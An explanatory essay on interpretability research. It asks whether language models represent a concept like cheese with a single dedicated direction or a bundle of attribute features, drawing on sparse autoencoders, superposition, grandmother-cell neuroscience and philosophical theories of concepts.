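# Whether a language model has one internal representation for a concept or only features that fire together

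## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the model turns them into output. One open question in the field is whether a model has a single internal variable for an ordinary concept such as cheese, or only variables for the properties of cheese, whose values rise together whenever cheese is the subject.

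Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "For the fondue she melted half a kilo of". Any good model will give "cheese" a high probability. It might do this with a *dedicated representation*, a single internal variable that means cheese, takes a high value here and is used by later parts of the model. Or it might use an *attribute bundle*, a set of variables for dairy, solid food, saltiness and aged food that are all high at once. Later parts of the model then respond to each variable separately. The dairy variable favours "milk", "butter" and "cheese", the solid-food variable counts against "milk", and the aged-food variable counts against "butter", so "cheese" gets the highest probability even though no single variable stands for it.

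Both models print the same word, so the difference shows only on the inside.

### What a model computes

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a fixed list of numbers, the token's embedding. The embedding takes no account of context: "cheese" starts from the same numbers in a recipe and in a photographer's instruction to smile. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both parts take the current list as input and add their result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the outcome as a running total:

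$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$. The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer for one token is an *activation vector*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Inside the MLP, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The entries of the intermediate vector are the *neurons*. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to think a single neuron might represent a property. The residual stream has no entries singled out in this way, so a property could lie along any *direction* in it, meaning any fixed vector of the same length.

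A layer can write a quantity to the stream by adding a multiple of a direction. A later part of the model, a *reader*, can recover the quantity by taking the dot product of the stream with a direction, which need not be the same one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a small example in which the directions for writing "cat" and "happy" overlap. A reader for "cat" still gets the exact value if its direction is at right angles to the one that writes "happy". So finding the direction a model uses to write something does not necessarily identify the direction it uses to read it.

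### The linear representation hypothesis

A *feature* is a property that the model represents internally. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction and an activation vector is a weighted sum of those directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

The vector $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on input $x$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They stress that only the step from features to activation vector is linear. Working out from raw text that a passage is about cheese can take any amount of nonlinear computation.

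Only a few of the enormous number of possible terms in the sum are usually large. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) write the sum as $f(x) = Az(x)$, where $z(x)$ lists the strength of every feature, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and the columns of the matrix $A$ are the directions. Their example is a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final. Its vector should let one recover that the text is about tennis, mentions each of the two players, describes a championship match and takes place in England. There are far more such features than the vector has entries, so their directions have to overlap. This overlap is called superposition.

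Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples to the strong version have accumulated. For example, transformer models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can call a nonlinear feature an exception.

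Neither version settles what happens with cheese, because the formula does not say which features appear in the sum. Both of these satisfy it:

$$h = a\,\phi_{\text{cheese}} + \text{other terms}$$

$$h = a_1\phi_{\text{dairy}} + a_2\phi_{\text{solid}} + a_3\phi_{\text{salty}} + a_4\phi_{\text{aged}} + \text{other terms}$$

The literature describes a concept sometimes as a bundle of attributes and sometimes as a single direction, often with little comment on the difference. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) illustrates the hypothesis with the token "Canada", whose vector it expects to be a sum of features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The list has no feature for Canada itself, which the hypothesis neither requires nor rules out. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe cats as a bundle of attributes: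 a region of activation space where furriness, pointy ears and many other features are all high. But their main example of a concept is a single direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet.

A model's features may also differ from the ones a person would think to look for. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When researchers looked instead for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by its color. A search for "cheese" could fail in the same way if the model's own category is, say, "fermented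 dairy that one can slice". Lewis Smith, in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), argues that even if everything in a network is a sum of directions, many of those directions might match no concept that a person would find interpretable. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has to name its model, its layer, its feature and the texts it covers. Claims about how a model represents cheese should probably do the same.

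### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidate features

If the hypothesis does not supply the list of features, researchers have to get it from the activations. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained on a model's activation vectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The SAEs had dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, which are called *latents*.

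An encoder first computes a value for every latent from the activation vector $x$:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

$W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up the latents' directions $d_i$, each scaled by its value:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

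$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, penalises inaccurate copies of the vector. The second penalises activity in the latents. This penalty is needed because, with more latents than the vector has entries, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the vector perfectly, and the penalty selects those that use little activity. Designers usually hold each $d_i$ to length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latent values, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

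In a made-up example with two-number activation vectors, the SAE has three latents, "dairy" along (1, 0), "solid" along (0, 1) and "liquid" along (0, −1). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and subtracts 0.1. $b_d$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The model processes "cheese" and produces the vector (3, 4).

- The encoder computes 2.9, 3.9 and −4.1, and ReLU turns these into 2.9, 3.9 and 0.
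- The decoder returns 2.9 × (1, 0) + 3.9 × (0, 1) = (2.9, 3.9).
- The reconstruction loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the penalty is 0.1 × 6.8 = 0.68, and the total is 0.70.

If a single "cheese" latent along (0.6, 0.8), the direction of (3, 4), replaces "dairy" and "solid", its value is 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 and the decoder returns (2.94, 3.92). The total loss falls to 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50, but the activation vector and what the model does with it have not changed. Whether the swap lowers the loss over a whole training set depends on how often dairy that is not solid and solids that are not dairy appear in it, since the new dictionary reconstructs those badly. The advantage of a single latent comes from the SAE's loss, so it is not evidence that the model itself has a single variable.

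After training, researchers label each latent based on the texts that activate it most, and they now mostly use another language model to write the labels. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, lists one from layer 15 of the open model Llama 3.1 8B with the machine-written label "specific types and characteristics of cheese". A dedicated representation of cheese would produce a latent like that, but an attribute bundle might too, by the arithmetic above.

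### Probes, ablation and steering

Three further tools recur in the experiments on this question.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors, such as whether a passage is about cheese. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues describe this as the distinction between the formation of a representation and its use.

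*Ablation* removes a direction $w$ from the activations and looks for changes in the output:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

In the two-number example, ablating "dairy" turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). If the model then gets worse at sentences about cheese, the direction mattered. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using the direction, or it may have used a second copy of the information elsewhere.

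*Steering* instead adds a direction, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation vector on texts that have the property minus the average on texts that lack it. Steering can have dramatic effects. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, and the model answered that it was the bridge. This is weaker evidence about mechanism than it appears because one added vector can act on several features at once, as Barez and colleagues point out. A difference of averages includes whatever differs between the two sets of texts, which may be more than one variable.

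### Why the answer matters

Many of the practical uses of interpretability depend on finding a concept in one place. Bricken and colleagues list what a good decomposition into features would allow, including monitoring a network for a particular feature and changing its behaviour predictably by changing a feature's value. If cheese has a dedicated representation, monitoring it requires tracking only one number, and deleting it requires removing only one direction. If cheese is an attribute bundle, monitoring it requires recognising a combination, and removing dairy, solid, salty and aged also damages whatever the model does with yoghurt, bread and ham. The same problem arises with concepts people may want to remove, such as explosives, whose ingredients and properties appear throughout ordinary chemistry.

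Concept erasure, which tries to delete a topic from a model permanently, can fail if it edits only some of the places where the model stores that topic. Most methods edit only the MLP layers. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that the token embeddings also hold part of the knowledge, and tested this on 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, in two open models. Their method writes each embedding as a sum of learned features plus a remainder, then subtracts only the features that belong to the concept. They then briefly retrained the edited models on a few paragraphs about the deleted concept and tested them with four-option questions, on which guessing scores 25%. On the Llama model, accuracy recovered to 70–76% after earlier methods, but only to 35% after embeddings and MLP layers were edited together.

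That is good evidence that a concept can sit in more than one part of a model. It is weaker evidence about whether any one of those parts holds a single variable or a bundle of features, since the method removes however many features it identifies as related. The method also largely avoids the problem of shared properties, because it edits only tokens that appear in its sample of text about the concept but not in its sample of general text. For cheese, that would probably mean changing "Gruyère" and leaving "milk" alone. Separating the two would be harder with an edit to the middle layers, where both may draw on the same dairy feature.

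## Dedicated, compositional and superposed codes

The number of neurons that fire for a concept is a poor guide to whether a model has a dedicated representation of it or a bundle of attributes. If a single neuron fires for cheese, the representation seems dedicated, and if hundreds fire, it seems to be a bundle, but many neurons might fire for one concept for two quite different reasons.

A concept that involves many neurons is usually called "distributed". Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the classic definition. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit, while in a distributed one, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. This definition doesn't specify what a unit's activity means. The pattern for cheese could consist of a dairy unit, a salty unit and so on, or it could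 be as arbitrary as the string of bits that stands for a letter in a computer file. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, complained that both terms invite misinterpretation and describe neural codes poorly.

### Four codes for sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described four ways for a group of neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), to represent coloured shapes. Circles, squares, triangles and stars in red, green, blue and black make sixteen objects, which the four codes could represent like this.

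A *local* code has sixteen neurons, one for each object:

| | red-circle neuron | red-square neuron | green-circle neuron | 13 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | all 0 |
| red square | 0 | 1 | 0 | all 0 |
| green circle | 0 | 0 | 1 | all 0 |

A *semi-local* code has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and each object turns on two of them:

| | red | green | blue | black | circle | square | triangle | star |
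|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| green circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A *semi-distributed* code also treats colour and shape separately, but the four colours share three neurons and the four shapes share another three:

| Colour | A | B | C | Shape | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
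| green | 1 | 1 | 0 | square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | triangle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| black | 1 | 1 | 1 | star | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No neuron here means green, but a later neuron can still detect green by computing A + B − C and firing when the result is above 1.5. Green gives 2, black gives 1, and red and blue give 0.

A *highly distributed* code has only four neurons. Four neurons have sixteen possible patterns, so each object gets one, without regard to its colour or shape:

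| | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1100 | 0011 | 1000 | 0110 |
| green | 0111 | 1001 | 0010 | 1110 |
| blue | 1010 | 0001 | 0101 | 1111 |
| black | 0100 | 1101 | 1011 | 0000 |

Thorpe's names suggest a scale that runs from local to distributed. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argues that the codes really differ in two separate ways. One is *composition*, the use of several independent features together to represent one object. The other is superposition, which in these codes means more features than neurons. Sorted like this, the codes fill a square:

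| | Without superposition | With superposition |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for each coloured shape | local (16 neurons) | highly distributed (4 neurons) |
| Separate features for colour and shape | semi-local (8 neurons) | semi-distributed (6 neurons) |

The rows separate a dedicated representation of cheese from a bundle of its attributes. The number of neurons that fire has more to do with the columns. The local and highly distributed codes both treat a red circle as a unit, with no part that stands for red. In the highly distributed code, a later neuron can pick out the red circle with a single direction, because the sum of the first two neurons minus the sum of the other two is 2 for the red circle and at most 1 for everything else. A language model could represent cheese in the same way, as one pattern over hundreds of neurons that also fire for unrelated things.

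Many neurons can fire for one feature even without superposition. In the earlier two-number example, dairy and solid together gave the activation vector (3, 4). Suppose another model has a cheese feature along (0.6, 0.8) and a train feature at right angles to it, along (0.8, −0.6). Cheese at strength 5 produces the same vector, so both entries are active although only one feature is. Olah calls this a trivial kind of distributed representation, since it is only a rotated version of a code with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that a code like this can involve every neuron in every input and still have no superposition.

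Hinton and colleagues had noticed a related difficulty in models of human memory. Some of these models have one unit per concept, but an active unit partly activates the units for similar concepts. Many units are then active whether the model gives each concept one unit or spreads it across several, so they found the two schemes hard to distinguish. Evidence for the attribute bundle must therefore show that parts of the pattern have separate meanings, because many neurons could fire for cheese under either scheme.

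### What the codes are good for

The choice of code limits what the next layer can compute. Suppose a later neuron should fire for red circles and green squares but not for red squares or green circles. With a local code this is easy, because the neuron only has to add up two inputs. With a semi-local code no choice of weights works, because

$$(w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{circle}}) + (w_{\text{green}} + w_{\text{square}}) = (w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{square}}) + (w_{\text{green}} + w_{\text{circle}})$$

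The two wanted objects always have the same combined total as the two unwanted ones, so the wanted ones cannot both be above a threshold while the unwanted ones are both below it. A network with another layer could avoid this limit by first building a neuron for each combination, which amounts to adding dedicated representations.

A semi-local code can also be ambiguous when it represents two objects at once. A red circle next to a green square turns on the same four neurons as a red square next to a green circle. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the model only adds a duck vector to a capybara vector, the sum is the same as for a capybara perched on a duck. One remedy they describe is to multiply the two vectors by different matrices before adding them, so that each animal's features point in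 different directions depending on whether it is on top or underneath.

Compositional codes, in return, help a network generalise. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections from all the active units, some of which are also active for gorillas, so the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, the connections from the shared ape units change back, and only the units that distinguish chimpanzees stay associated with liking onions. In a purely local code, a new fact about chimpanzees changes nothing for gorillas unless some extra mechanism carries it over. However, a single unit provides what Hinton and colleagues call a "handle", which makes it easy to attach purely conventional properties, such as a name. A language model can presumably use both, because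 much of what is true of cheese also applies to other dairy foods, but the name "cheese" does not.

The highly distributed code saves neurons, but a later neuron cannot detect red from the codes in the table above. The red circle (1100) and the red square (0011) add up to 1111, and so do the blue circle (1010) and the blue triangle (0101), so the argument about equal totals applies again. The code also cannot represent anything in between the sixteen objects, such as Olah's example of a purple square with rounded corners.

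### How much fits into a given number of neurons

Composition and superposition compete for the same room. If $m$ neurons are each on or off, they have $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, there are $2^n$ combinations, and each needs its own pattern:

$$2^n \le 2^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \le m$$

A group of $m$ neurons can hold at most $m$ freely combining features, or $2^m$ items if only one is ever present at a time. In the second case, recovering an item takes a nonlinear step, such as a threshold. Four neurons can represent dairy, solid, salty and aged in every combination, or sixteen foods that never appear together. Twenty neurons can hold 20 features or about a million items. Olah argues that generalising to new cases comes from composition, while storing more features than there are neurons comes from superposition, so a network has to give up some of one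 benefit to get more of the other. People often credit both benefits to distributed representations without separating the two.

Networks can mix the two because most combinations never occur. A paragraph about fondue may involve cheese, wine and Switzerland, but it is unlikely to involve baseball and tax law as well. Suppose there are 1,000 features and at most three are ever active together. The number of possible combinations is then

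$$\binom{1000}{3} + \binom{1000}{2} + \binom{1000}{1} + 1 = 166{,}667{,}501$$

This is less than $2^{28}$, so 28 on-off neurons have enough patterns, whereas 1,000 would be needed if the features could combine freely. Reading the features back with simple weighted sums takes more than 28 neurons, however. The semi-distributed code also saves neurons by using the fact that some combinations never occur. No object is both red and green, so the colours can share neurons. Every object has both a colour and a shape, so colours and shapes get separate neurons.

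Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. With 20 features and 5 numbers, a network whose features were often active stored the five most important and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, in overlapping directions. In the smallest case, with two features and a single number, the best solution when both features are rare enough is to store one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. The two then cancel out on the few occasions when both are present. Features that often occur together also tended to get directions at right angles to each other. If large models do likewise, the directions for dairy and solid would hardly overlap, while the direction for dairy might well overlap with one for something from tax law. It is very uncertain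 whether large models do this, because the networks in the study were tiny and their data artificial.

There is a limit to how far superposition can go. A result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering lists that are mostly zeros from a few measurements, implies that if each feature is active on a fixed fraction $p$ of inputs, then

$$m \ge C\, n\, p \log(1/p)$$

for some constant $C$. For a given $p$, then, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. But the proportion depends heavily on rarity: going from features that are active on one input in a hundred to one in a thousand raises the ceiling about 6.7 times. Many of the things a language model knows about are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues note that models know of individuals, including some of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million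 tokens. If there is room for them, a shortage of neurons is not much of a reason to expect a model to do without a variable for cheese.

### Why a successful probe proves little

If counting neurons does not help, the obvious next step is to train a linear probe for cheese. Thorpe's local code shows what can go wrong. A probe for "red" on that code can simply add up four neurons:

$$\text{red circle} + \text{red square} + \text{red triangle} + \text{red star}$$

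The sum is 1 for every red object and 0 for everything else, so the probe is always right. But, as Olah remarks, it does not seem reasonable to say the code has a red feature. It has four unrelated neurons, and the person who trained the probe supplied the category "red".

Suppose a model has only on-off variables for dairy, solid and aged, and that cheese is the only thing it reads about that has all three. A probe that adds them and applies a threshold of 2.5 detects cheese perfectly. Now suppose the model has dedicated variables for cheese, milk, butter and yoghurt but none for dairy. A probe that adds those four detects dairy perfectly. A probe for cheese can therefore succeed when the model represents cheese only as a bundle of attributes, and a probe for dairy can succeed when the model has dedicated variables only for individual foods. Failure is somewhat more informative. For example,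 no linear probe can find red in the highly distributed code, where red has no direction.

A probe may also find a direction that the model barely uses. Wattenberg and Viégas construct a hypothetical case in which a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector:

$$t'_i = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

Suppose toxic content has the direction $v$ before this layer. After the layer, the model holds it along $v$ for the current token and along $Av$ for the previous one. If researchers train a probe only on the last token of each prompt, and that token is usually a harmless word such as "the", the probe will find $Av$. This direction may predict toxic text very well, but subtracting it from the activations leaves $v$ in place, and $v$ may have more influence on the next word. The paper calls this part of its analysis speculative, though it cites several experiments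 on real models in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

Neuroscientists have debated the same question for decades by asking whether the brain has a cell for one's grandmother. The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students in the late 1960s, in which a surgeon removes every cell that represents a patient's mother and then turns to grandmother cells. Even in the story, there were several thousand such cells per person. Most neuroscientists came to regard the idea as a caricature, until recordings from human patients revived it.

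Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. For each picture that made a cell respond, the researchers later showed the patient three to eight different views of the same subject. They recorded 993 units, each either one neuron or a few neighbours that the electrode could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to varied pictures of the same person, building, animal or object, including two that responded to particular foods.

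One cell fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and for almost nothing else in a set of 87 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. No set of visual attributes covers both a face and a string of letters. A third cell responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

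Quian Quiroga did not regard these neurons as grandmother cells in the original sense, according to *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea. The result looks like strong evidence for dedicated cells, and the popular press took it that way, but the 2005 paper already gave reasons for caution. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects. A session lasted about half an hour, enough to test only a tiny share of what a person can recognise. If the researchers could find a picture that excited a cell in so short a time, other pictures would probably have excited it too.

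Thorpe, in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, also considers the hit rate a problem. As a rough calculation, suppose an adult can recognise 20,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one of them. An average session tested 42 units on 88 pictures, so the expected number of responsive units is 42 × 88 / 20,000, or about 0.18 per session, which is one every five or six sessions. The researchers found about eight per session. Using pictures that patients already knew well must have raised the number, but it would have to account for a more than fortyfold difference.

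The year after the Aniston report, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. They asked what fraction $a$ of all the things a person knows a typical cell responds to. If a cell responds to $s$ out of $S$ pictures, and every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

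$$f(a) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\, a^s (1-a)^{S-s}$$

For a cell that responds to one picture in a hundred, the most likely value of $a$ is 1%, which would mean that it responds to 200 out of 20,000 things. Extending the formula to whole sessions and applying it to 1,425 units from 11 patients gave an average estimate for $a$ of 0.54%. If there are 10,000 to 30,000 recognisable things, a typical cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. The region has about a billion neurons, so about five million would respond to any one thing.

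These figures are rough. The method assumes all cells are equally selective and respond independently. At 0.54% it predicts about 16 responsive units in an average session, twice as many as the researchers found, perhaps because some units had no part in recognising things. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9%. The researchers expected other biases to push the estimate upwards, because electrodes miss silent cells and familiar pictures probably excite more cells than unfamiliar ones. They also acknowledged that the cells might track only what has recently been relevant, perhaps a few hundred things. In that case each cell might respond to just one or a few of them, though millions of cells would still respond to each thing.

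So millions of other cells probably responded to Aniston too, and the Aniston cell probably responded to other things. Neither fact implies that the brain represents Aniston as a bundle of attributes. The next day the cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in the series *Friends*. The cell may have represented a property the two actresses share, such as being in *Friends*, with Aniston represented by a combination of many such properties. Or each actress may have had her own pattern of active cells, and the two patterns overlapped in this cell. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that cells in this region mostly lack information about sensory features, which the brain keeps in the neocortex. That is evidence against a bundle of visual attributes, but it doesn't rule out a bundle of non-visual ones, such as being in *Friends*.

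The word "distributed" still causes confusion here. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, a more recent analysis of 721 neurons from 24 people, concludes that the hippocampus represents five broad categories of picture in a distributed manner. It bases this on the share of recorded neurons that help tell the categories apart. We would expect a large share under composition, superposition, or a mere rotation.

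Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing*, accept that grandmother cells may exist but are not convinced that they have any effect. They compare the cells to a coloured light on a food-serving machine. Someone watching could learn something from the light, but the machine would run just as well without it. Recordings alone cannot answer this objection, but in a language model, at least, researchers can test it by ablation.

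## Whether a concept is more than its attributes

Suppose researchers list every attribute that a model associates with cheese and subtract them from the model's activation vector for cheese. If the model represents cheese only as a bundle of attributes, nothing specific to cheese will remain. Anything specific to cheese that remains is an *identity component*, a part of the representation that means cheese itself rather than any of its properties. Philosophers and psychologists debated whether human concepts have such a component long before language models existed.

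### Three theories of concepts

In 1963 Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed that the meaning of a word breaks down into smaller parts, as in a dictionary definition. Their best-known example is "bachelor", which in its usual sense combines human, male and never married. They called parts that recur across many words, such as human and male, *markers*, and whatever was peculiar to one word a *distinguisher*. Cheese might have the markers food and dairy, and the distinguisher "made by draining curdled milk".

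The four attributes used so far (dairy, solid, salty and aged) would make a poor definition of cheese. Smen, a salted Moroccan butter aged for months, has all four but is not cheese. Fresh mozzarella is cheese, even though it is not aged and is hardly salty.

Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s suggested a looser theory. People treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. A concept might therefore be a *prototype*, a list of typical attributes with a weight for each, and a thing belongs to the concept if its weighted total is high enough:

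$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, x_j$$

Cheddar gets a high score for cheese, mozzarella gets a lower one, and smen is a borderline case. The score is a dot product, which is also what a component of a language model computes when it reads a representation.

Fodor later abandoned definitions and rejected prototypes too. He objected, among other things, that prototypes do not combine properly. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, although it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. By 1998 he held that most everyday concepts have no parts. On this view, a thought is about cheese because the thinker's symbol for cheese has the right kind of causal connection to cheese. People know that cheese is a dairy food, but for Fodor that knowledge is not part of the concept.

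*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) reviews Fodor's case against definitions. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued that any way of separating what is true by definition from what is merely true is circular. Attempts to define ordinary words have had few successes beyond "bachelor" and "vixen". There is little evidence that children learn basic meanings first and then assemble them into complex ones. Fodor's remaining argument concerns what is left when one part of a definition is removed.

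The first two theories correspond to an attribute bundle, with all-or-nothing attributes in one and weighted attributes in the other. Fodor's later theory corresponds to a dedicated representation. Katz and Fodor's distinguisher falls in between, since it gives a word a component of its own in addition to shared attributes.

### Taking the colour out of red

Fodor called his argument the residuum problem. If a meaning is made of parts, removing one part should leave another possible meaning. This works for "bachelor", because removing "never married" leaves "human" and "male", which mean man or boy. But everything red is coloured, so the definition of "red" should include colour plus whatever separates red from blue and green. If colour is removed, Fodor wrote, what is left "doesn't seem to be a possible meaning". Anything that had the leftover part would have to be coloured, so that part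 would pick out red things by itself and colour would be redundant.

Cheese does better than red on this test. If cheese is a food made by draining curdled milk, taking out the milk leaves a food made by draining curd, which also describes tofu. Cheddar is closer to red, because it is hard to say what would be left of cheddar without the cheese, other than facts about how it tastes and where it comes from.

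For a neural network, the leftover part need not be a possible meaning in Fodor's sense. One can always subtract one vector from another, and the result is a vector. Suppose the attributes that are active for cheese have directions that span some subspace, and let $P$ be the projection onto it. The activation vector then splits into

$$h_{\text{cheese}} = P h_{\text{cheese}} + r$$

where $r$ is the remainder. If dairy lies along (1, 0, 0), solid lies along (0, 1, 0) and the vector for cheese is (3, 4, 2), the remainder is (0, 0, 2). It is a candidate for an identity component.

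Redundancy isn't much of an objection in a network either. Even if the rest of the representation were enough to identify cheese, a separate dairy component would help the model generalise from one dairy food to another, as the shared ape units do in Hinton and colleagues' example. Grindrod raises a different difficulty. Features have strengths, so one can ask what it would mean to halve the "royal" part of "king". In a language model, the strength might track how strongly the text suggests the property or how relevant the property is to the next word, but these are guesses.

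There are two problems with treating $r$ as an identity component straight away. First, $r$ depends on the list of attributes. If the list omits "curdled", $r$ will contain it, and a researcher might mistake a forgotten attribute for cheese's identity component. If the list is too long, $r$ disappears for a trivial reason. In a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, any 4,096 independent directions span the whole space, so the remainder is zero for every concept. Second, $r$ may vary from text to text.

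### A remainder that changes with the context

Paul Smolensky gave an example of this in 1988, in a debate with Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn over whether neural networks could have thoughts with parts. He imagined a network that represents a cup of coffee by many small features, such as an upright container, a porcelain surface, a finger-sized handle, a hot brown liquid and a burnt smell. He found the part that stands for coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. That part includes the hot brown liquid and the burnt smell, but also features such as brown liquid touching porcelain, which belong to coffee only when it is in a cup.

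If one instead subtracts a can without coffee from a can with coffee, the result represents ground coffee. The same subtraction with a tree gives coffee beans. Smolensky concluded that the network has a family of similar coffee patterns rather than a single one that it inserts into every scene. For many purposes, the patterns are similar enough.

This is essentially how researchers compute a steering vector, except that they subtract averages. Averaging over many kinds of text cancels some of the variation, but it always produces a vector, even if no component is common to all the texts. To look for a common component for cheese, one would have to compare the remainder in a sentence about fondue, where cheese is a hot liquid, with the remainder in sentences about a cheeseboard or a grater. A part that is the same in all of them would be a much better candidate for an identity component than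 any single difference vector.

Smolensky invented his features to make the point. If a network also had one context-free unit for coffee, the remainder would include a part that stayed the same across contexts. The example therefore shows that a network could represent coffee without such a part, but not that real networks do.

### Whether sparse autoencoders revive the theory of parts

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to provide real features in place of the ones Smolensky invented, and they may revive Katz and Fodor's theory. If an SAE can rebuild the vector for "king" from latents such as masculine, royal, leader and head of family, those latents look like the parts of its meaning. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view. It would also explain how context changes a word's meaning. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model's layers might remove ferocious, dangerous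 and large from the vector for "lion" and add cuddly and soft.

The view also avoids some of the trouble with definitions. Older theories required a yes-or-no answer about whether a part belonged to a meaning, whereas a feature can contribute to any degree, so a concept made of features is closer to a prototype than to a definition. Researchers also find the features by training on huge amounts of real text, evidence that philosophers who tried to define words by reflection alone never had.

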